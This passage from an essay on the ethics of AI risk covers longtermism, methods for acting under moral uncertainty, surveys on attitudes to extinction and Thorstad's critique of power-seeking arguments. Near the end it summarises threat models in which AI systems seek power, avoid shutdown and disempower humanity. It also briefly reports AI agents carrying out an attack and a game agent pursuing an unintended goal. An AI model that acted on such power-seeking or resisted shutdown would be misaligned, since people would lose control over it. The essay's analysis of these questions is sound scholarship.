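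On Curran's account, people in the far future have only weak claims, even if we assume they have claims at all, because our ability to affect their lives is limited. The number of people does not make these claims stronger. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran similarly argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the theory that acts must be justifiable to each person they affect.

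Not everyone who limits aggregation agrees. Francis argues that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm rather than protect a few who would certainly suffer the same harm. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to reject limits on aggregation than to adapt to them, because hardly any real longtermist projects offer far-future people a large and reliable benefit. Curran leaves the question open. A rule that forbids Arthur to fund the research might also forbid much ordinary disaster prevention, and Curran suggests that there may be no consistent theory that both favors saving the man from the train and permits work on catastrophic risks.

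### When nobody knows which way the effects run

Even someone who accepts expected value and adds up every claim may be unable to complete the calculation. Almost any act has consequences that last for centuries. Stopping to help a stranger delays a few other people, which can change who meets whom and which children are born. In a 2016 paper on "cluelessness", Greaves argues that this kind of uncertainty is harmless because we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. Deciding is difficult when we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no way to weigh them.

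Many efforts to make AI safer could do harm instead. Safety research might prevent a takeover, but it might also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Warnings about powerful AI might attract investors rather than lead to regulation. A pause might give researchers time, or it might let a less careful country take the lead.

In such cases, it may be unreasonable to settle on a single probability. Suppose the evidence allows anything from a 1 in 100,000 rise in the chance of extinction to a 1 in 10,000 fall. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the programme's expected effect lies somewhere between 1 billion lives lost and 10 billion lives saved. The programme is then neither clearly better nor clearly worse than bednets. Beckstead and Thomas note Mogensen's worry that when the stakes are this high, imprecise probabilities tend to make almost any option permissible. The long-term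 effects of bednets are uncertain too, because saving children also changes the size of later populations and much else.

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work on unawareness extends the problem to consequences that people overlook altogether or can describe only very vaguely. Someone in 1800, for example, could not have assigned a probability to a computer virus. DiGiovanni argues that we have no good reason to assume that the consequences we haven't thought of will cancel out. If he is right, caring equally about everyone, whenever they live, may give a person no guidance about what to do.

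One response is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni objects that the answer can depend on how we divide up the effects, and that we need a reason to prefer one division to another. A longtermist can also reply that extinction is unusually easy to evaluate because it is permanent. Its permanence helps us judge how bad extinction would be, but most of the disagreement about AI is over which policies make extinction less likely.

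Cluelessness is a greater problem for the long-run argument than for the modest conclusion. If only the next few decades count, the effect of the programme in the example would be somewhere between causing the deaths of 80,000 people alive today and saving 800,000. That range includes zero, so someone who thinks safety work could easily backfire has a reason to hesitate. But evidence can narrow the range within a few years, because people can observe whether a safety technique works and whether companies use it to build faster.

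### Three ways to share a decision

Suppose someone has thought hard about this and still doesn't know which moral view is right. They have 10% confidence in a view on which caution is better than speed by 1,000,000 units, and 90% confidence in a view on which speed is better by 10 units.

One method, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. It multiplies what is at stake on each view by the confidence in that view. Suppose we have 10% confidence in a view that puts 1,000,000 units of value at stake in favour of caution, and 90% confidence in one that puts 10 units at stake in favour of speed. Caution then scores 100,000 and speed scores 9, so the method recommends caution, the minority view's choice. It would do so until confidence in that view fell below about 1 in 100,000.

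The second method is a moral parliament, which Bostrom and Ord have developed. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so this parliament has 10 delegates for caution and 90 for speed. The delegates bargain and then vote. On a single yes-or-no question the majority would win, so one version has delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The 10 cautious delegates care far more about AI than about anything else on the agenda. They might offer their votes on health and taxes in exchange for caution on AI, and the majority might accept because it would lose so little by agreeing.

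Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, proposed a third method called worldview diversification. A funder divides its money among the worldviews it finds plausible and tries to do as much good as possible by the standards of each. If it divides $100 million in proportion to its confidence in each worldview, it spends $10 million on caution and $90 million on speed. Dividing the money has a practical advantage, because the first few million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last few million spent on a crowded one.

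Diversification works best when the worldviews imply different but compatible priorities. If the priorities conflict, as in this example, a funder could end up paying one group to slow AI down and another to speed it up. A parliament would look for a compromise that both sides prefer to this split, such as faster medical research combined with a pause before developers deploy the most powerful systems.

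A simpler option is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be true. Beckstead and Thomas cite Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend this rule as "My Favourite Theory". Here it means choosing speed, however much is at stake according to the other view. Its drawback is that the answer depends on how we count the views. Someone might have 40% confidence in the total view and 20% in each of three person-affecting views. The total view is then the favourite, although the person has 60% confidence that some person-affecting view is right.

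### Why population ethics gives the total view an advantage

Greaves and Ord applied the first method to population ethics. They found that, as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly favours the recommendations of the total view and critical-level views, even for someone with little confidence in them. This is because the stakes on those views grow with the number of future lives. On the present-people view, the stakes cannot exceed the interests of the 8 billion people alive now, and on the average view, doubling the number of equally happy people does not double the stakes.

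Under the earlier assumptions, a person needs little confidence in the total view to favor AI safety spending or the ten-year delay. Spending $10 billion on AI safety saves 800,000 living people and, if the total view is right, another 10 billion future lives. Spending the same amount on bednets saves 2.5 million people. AI safety has the higher expected value for anyone whose confidence in the total view is above about 1 in 6,000. The delay does harm equivalent to the loss of 30 billion lives but saves a trillion lives if the total view is right, so the threshold for favoring it is about 3%.

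Under this method, a longtermist doesn't have to win the argument about population ethics, because a small doubt in the opponent's mind is enough. But other views can have equally large stakes. Suppose the example with 1,000,000 units also includes a 10% chance that the future would contain more suffering than happiness and that preserving it would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The two high-stakes views then cancel out, and the remaining 80% of confidence favours speed by eight units. If confidence in the pessimistic view rose by one percentage point, the case against preserving the future would become overwhelming. The decision therefore depends on small differences between high-stakes views, which are the views people find hardest to assess.

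The units are also open to dispute. Saying that one view has 1,000,000 at stake and another has 10 assumes a common scale, which neither view provides, so choosing one is a further value judgment. The bednet calculation counted saving a living person equally on both views. That seems natural, but a defender of the present-people view could say that living people matter far more on that view because nobody else counts. One could also adjust the scales so that each view has the same amount at stake in the decision. In the first example, caution would then get 10% of the weight and speed 90%, so the change of scale would change the answer from caution to speed.

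Changing the scale doesn't remove the problem of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each moral view ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome counts, and that the uncertain person does the same. Suppose also that the person never goes against a preference that all the views share. Then

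the person's utility = α₁ × u₁ + α₂ × u₂ + … + αₙ × uₙ

where each u is the utility that one view assigns and each α is the weight the person gives that view. Every weight must be above zero. If even one view puts no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, and the person is fanatical. Lowering that view's weight means that only a larger prize can tempt them, but some prize always will.

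So a person who thinks fanaticism is almost certainly wrong still has to act like a fanatic if they treat moral uncertainty this way. Beckstead and Thomas say one could reasonably take this as an objection to the method. My Favourite Theory avoids the result. Some philosophers avoid it by denying that there are special rules for acting under moral uncertainty. They hold that people should do what is in fact right. That may be true, but it offers little help to someone who doesn't know what is right.

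### How the choice of method changes the answer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built online tools for exploring these choices. In its moral parliament tool, users choose worldviews, set how much influence each has and pick a method for combining them. The tool then divides a budget among charitable projects. Changing either the worldviews or the method can change the division.

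A small version of the same exercise uses only the total view and the present-people view, with the earlier figures for AI safety, bednets and a ten-year delay. It gives a living person's life the same value on both views.

| Confidence in the total view | $10 billion, by expected choiceworthiness | $10 billion, by My Favourite Theory | $10 billion, divided by confidence | Ten-year delay, by expected choiceworthiness | Ten-year delay, by My Favourite Theory |
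|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | All to bednets | All to bednets | $1 million to AI safety | No | No |
| 1% | All to AI safety | All to bednets | $100 million to AI safety | No | No |
| 10% | All to AI safety | All to bednets | $1 billion to AI safety | Yes | No |
| 60% | All to AI safety | All to AI safety | $6 billion to AI safety | Yes | Yes |

Three people who agree on every fact and every moral probability, including a 10% chance that the values favoring AI safety are right, could still give it all of the money, none of it or a tenth of it, because they use different methods to decide. Dividing the budget in proportion to confidence is the only one of these methods in which funding changes gradually as confidence changes, which may be why it appeals to funders who expect to revise their views. It is also the easiest to defend to people with different values, since every worldview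 with real support gets some money.

A funder can give each worldview its own budget, but delay is harder to divide because everyone has to live with the same date for advanced AI. A parliament could still settle on a delay between the 9.4 and 90 years of the earlier timing example, perhaps 15 years with stricter testing. That would still deprive many living people of the chance of a much longer life, and it would leave a risk of about 11% at launch, which is far too high on the total view.

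## Whether people disagree because of values or because of facts

Someone who opposes a long delay may reject the total view, or may think that AI is unlikely to kill anyone. A moral parliament might help with the disagreement about values, but only evidence can settle the one about risk.

### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the source of such disagreements using long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often covers AI. The interviews date from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk.

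The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For each of these pairs, the models listed the premises that clashed and picked out the "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. The last row of the table is the remainder after the other four rows.

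| Kind of premise | Example from the podcast | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and will start to modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
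| Value judgment | Contact with real people is better than contact with an AI | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine | About 5% | About 4% |

The first three kinds are factual premises in the broad sense, and together account for about 85% of the root disagreements. A typical pair is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

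The method can also detect disputes about values. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of the disagreements, because guests differed over whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. That share was higher than the researchers expected, but the debate is small and the difference was not statistically significant.

The result for existential risk is not very surprising. Whether AI threatens humanity is mainly a factual question, so people who disagree about it will mostly disagree about facts. But guests who agree that extinction would be unacceptable may still differ over how much living people should give up to prevent it. The 11% figure also counts disagreements without measuring how much each one matters. Two people might disagree about ten factual claims and one value judgment, and the value judgment could still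 determine what each of them would do.

Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgments from the rest of what a guest said. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the models interpreted individual speakers well. The review is weaker evidence that the models correctly identified why two speakers disagreed.

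None of the five categories covers standards of evidence, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument about something that has never happened. An earlier study suggests that these standards matter a great deal.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic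 put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

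The groups ended more than 160-fold apart on the risk by 2100, and many participants did not attribute even their small changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They expected powerful AI about equally, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

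The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers should be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most sceptics were not persuaded by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. They said this three years before AI agents carried out the attack that helped change Amodei's mind.

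The forecasts reflected different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

One reader of the results suggested that the worried group had to argue at length, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point out that it never has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that can't persuade good forecasters is probably not strong enough. Both have a point. The lack of a precedent doesn't show that a catastrophe isn't coming, but many of the unprecedented catastrophes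 people imagine never happen.

People's standards of evidence are hard to change by presenting more evidence, because they use those standards to decide what the evidence shows. This problem also arises outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with opponents reported some change in either side's beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

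Values still affect how much the forecasts matter. The groups nearly agree that AI could do severe harm within a thousand years. Severe harm here includes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. On the present-people view, harm in 2450 is irrelevant. Someone who gives all generations equal weight should find the sceptics' 30% forecast alarming, though they would also have to believe that work done now can affect what happens that far in the future.

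### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Neither study covered premise 5, the claim that losing the future is itself a great moral loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public about a version of this claim in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

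If only the immediate deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large, because it accounts for the deaths of 80% of people and the second for 20%. But if the survivors could rebuild, only the third outcome destroys humanity's future. The researchers therefore say that people who consider the second difference greater find extinction "uniquely bad".

Different participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The last described a very long future, better than today in every way, that humanity would reach unless everyone died. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad for each version.

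| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the plain version, the British public and people devoted to reducing existential risk are 62 percentage points apart. When both groups read about a long and very good future, the difference falls to 18 points. Much of the original difference seems to come from what people had in mind when they answered. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions support this, since they make the immediate suffering less vivid, although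 the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

The comparison has limits. The last column is based on only 28 people in the plain version and 37 in the other, and since 86% of them already found extinction uniquely bad, their figure could not rise much. The description of the good future also rules out war, crime and depression. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Anyone who expects this could accept the total view and still see less to lose than a longtermist does.

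Finding extinction uniquely bad doesn't require the total view either. In the last version, participants were told that human knowledge and culture would be "lost forever" if everyone died. Some may have wanted to preserve those things, as Frick's view would suggest, without thinking it is good to create more happy people.

### Intuitions about creating lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested the public's views on population more directly, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people thought that it takes more than one happy person to make up for one unhappy person. In a pilot study, participants imagined a button that would create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant would press it only if the world also contained 1,000 happy people.

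However, Caviola and colleagues found that participants weakly preferred creating a new person even when that person's happiness would be neutral. The participants did not treat new lives as morally neutral, which counts against the idea that person-affecting views are simply common sense.

Writers on both sides have used these results. MacAskill reported that people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this is true of only one question in the survey. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that most people's beliefs support work to prevent futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Whether that work should be a priority also depends on whether such futures are likely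 enough and preventable, which are factual questions.

The finding about suffering may depend on how the researchers asked about it. A reviewer quoted in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical* thought that the wording might have biased the answers and that the researchers drew their conclusion too quickly. The evaluation also recommends repeating the neutral-lives experiment around the world to see whether the answers vary with living conditions.

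### One priority among several

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how people rank extinction against other problems. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority" when asked about extinction alone. But when another American sample ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People seem to accept something like the modest conclusion but not the priority conclusion. The questions covered extinction from any cause, though, not AI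 in particular.

The median American thought society should spend 11% of the world's income on reducing extinction risk, far more than the 1% Ord suggested as an eventual goal. The median American also guessed that society already spends 2%, over 2,000 times the level Ord described. These answers are better evidence that people want a large increase than that they want any particular budget.

Few people rejected the priority conclusion because they thought the risk was negligible. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. But respondents said the risk would have to be much higher for extinction to become the top priority, with medians of 30% in the United States and 40% in China. A 30% risk means 2.4 billion expected deaths among people alive today. That threshold is high even if only people alive today count, so disagreement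 about future people cannot fully explain why the public ranks extinction so low.

Two experiments tested ways to raise the priority people give to preventing human extinction. In one, some participants first said how high the risk of everyone in a city of a million people dying would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median risk they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other problems. In the other, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. They gave extinction no more priority than untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

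Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Those priorities may also depend on beliefs that the surveys barely measured. For example, people may doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well, which is a disagreement with longtermists about facts, or they may believe that existing suffering has a stronger claim, which is a disagreement about values.

### Whether the field's values are unusual

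Cremer and Kemp claimed that few people share the moral views behind existential risk research, and the surveys partly support this. Without prompting, most of the public do not find extinction uniquely bad, whereas nearly all the people devoted to preventing it do. Most people also give other problems a higher priority.

Concern for later generations is much more common. *Responsibility to future generations* reports four surveys across 34 countries in which people cared about future generations even when this required some sacrifice in the present. This concern was almost unrelated to political ideology, age or gender. But the share of people who expressed it ranged from 25% to 79% in older European surveys about protecting the environment, which asked about it in different ways.

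Such surveys measure something weaker than strong longtermism. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes a questionnaire that researchers use to identify "longtermists". The questionnaire is based on three ideas: concern for future people, humanity's great potential if extinction risk falls, and the present generation's ability to improve the future. A person could accept all three and still reject strong longtermism.

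The objection that these values are unrepresentative is therefore strongest against the priority and delay conclusions. It is weak against the modest conclusion, because large majorities think extinction would be bad and want society to do more to prevent it.

Even a perfect survey would not show which values are right. Large majorities have accepted slavery, which was wrong. People's first answers may also differ from what they would think after reflection, as the effect of a short reminder shows. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* says the public's views look inconsistent. People give extra weight to suffering but favour creating neutral lives, and they think adding unhappy people can be good if it raises average happiness. The commenter thinks philosophers may reasonably discount the opinions of people who have not studied the subject.

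That last step is too quick. Arrhenius showed that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition that seems obvious, so philosophers also have to give up some of their intuitions. Specialists may be better at finding contradictions without being better at deciding which intuition to drop. Popularity matters more when governments act, because citizens pay for a policy and live with its risks. They therefore have a claim to a say in it, whether or not their moral views are correct.

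### If the factual case is weak

Longtermists also depend on facts that many people dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by Thorstad, examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that only look safe.
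4. Some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people.
5. This will end with humanity losing all power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Only the last step depends mainly on values. Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth steps, which supporters usually defend by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

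Supporters point out that training often produces unintended goals. For example, one system learned to collect keys in a game instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad answers that such mistakes come from simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

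A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real power. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened even though today's models can explain why such attacks are wrong. But it does not show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to possible situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being switched off ends them, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a large set of harmless activities, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that conclusion is absurd, counting how many reward assignments favour a behaviour is a poor way to predict what a trained system will do.

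These objections weaken a leading argument for AI risk, but they do not show that the risk is tiny. Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of AI systems would seek catastrophic power. But if companies deploy millions of powerful systems, a few dangerous ones might be enough to cause a catastrophe. People could also use obedient AI to seize power.

Suppose someone accepts all of Greaves and MacAskill's values and their estimate of 100 trillion future lives, but thinks the risk from AI is 1 in 5 million instead of 1 in 1,000. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety spending would then do about as much good as pandemic preparedness, and slightly less than bednets. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, AI safety and pandemic preparedness would both still do far more good than bednets, but AI safety would no longer do more good than pandemic preparedness.

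A more moderate doubt might lower someone's estimate of the risk over the next decade from 1% to 0.1%. AI safety would still be far ahead of bednets if they give full weight to 100 trillion future lives. The change matters much more on the present-people view, where AI safety would then be very unlikely to match bednets.
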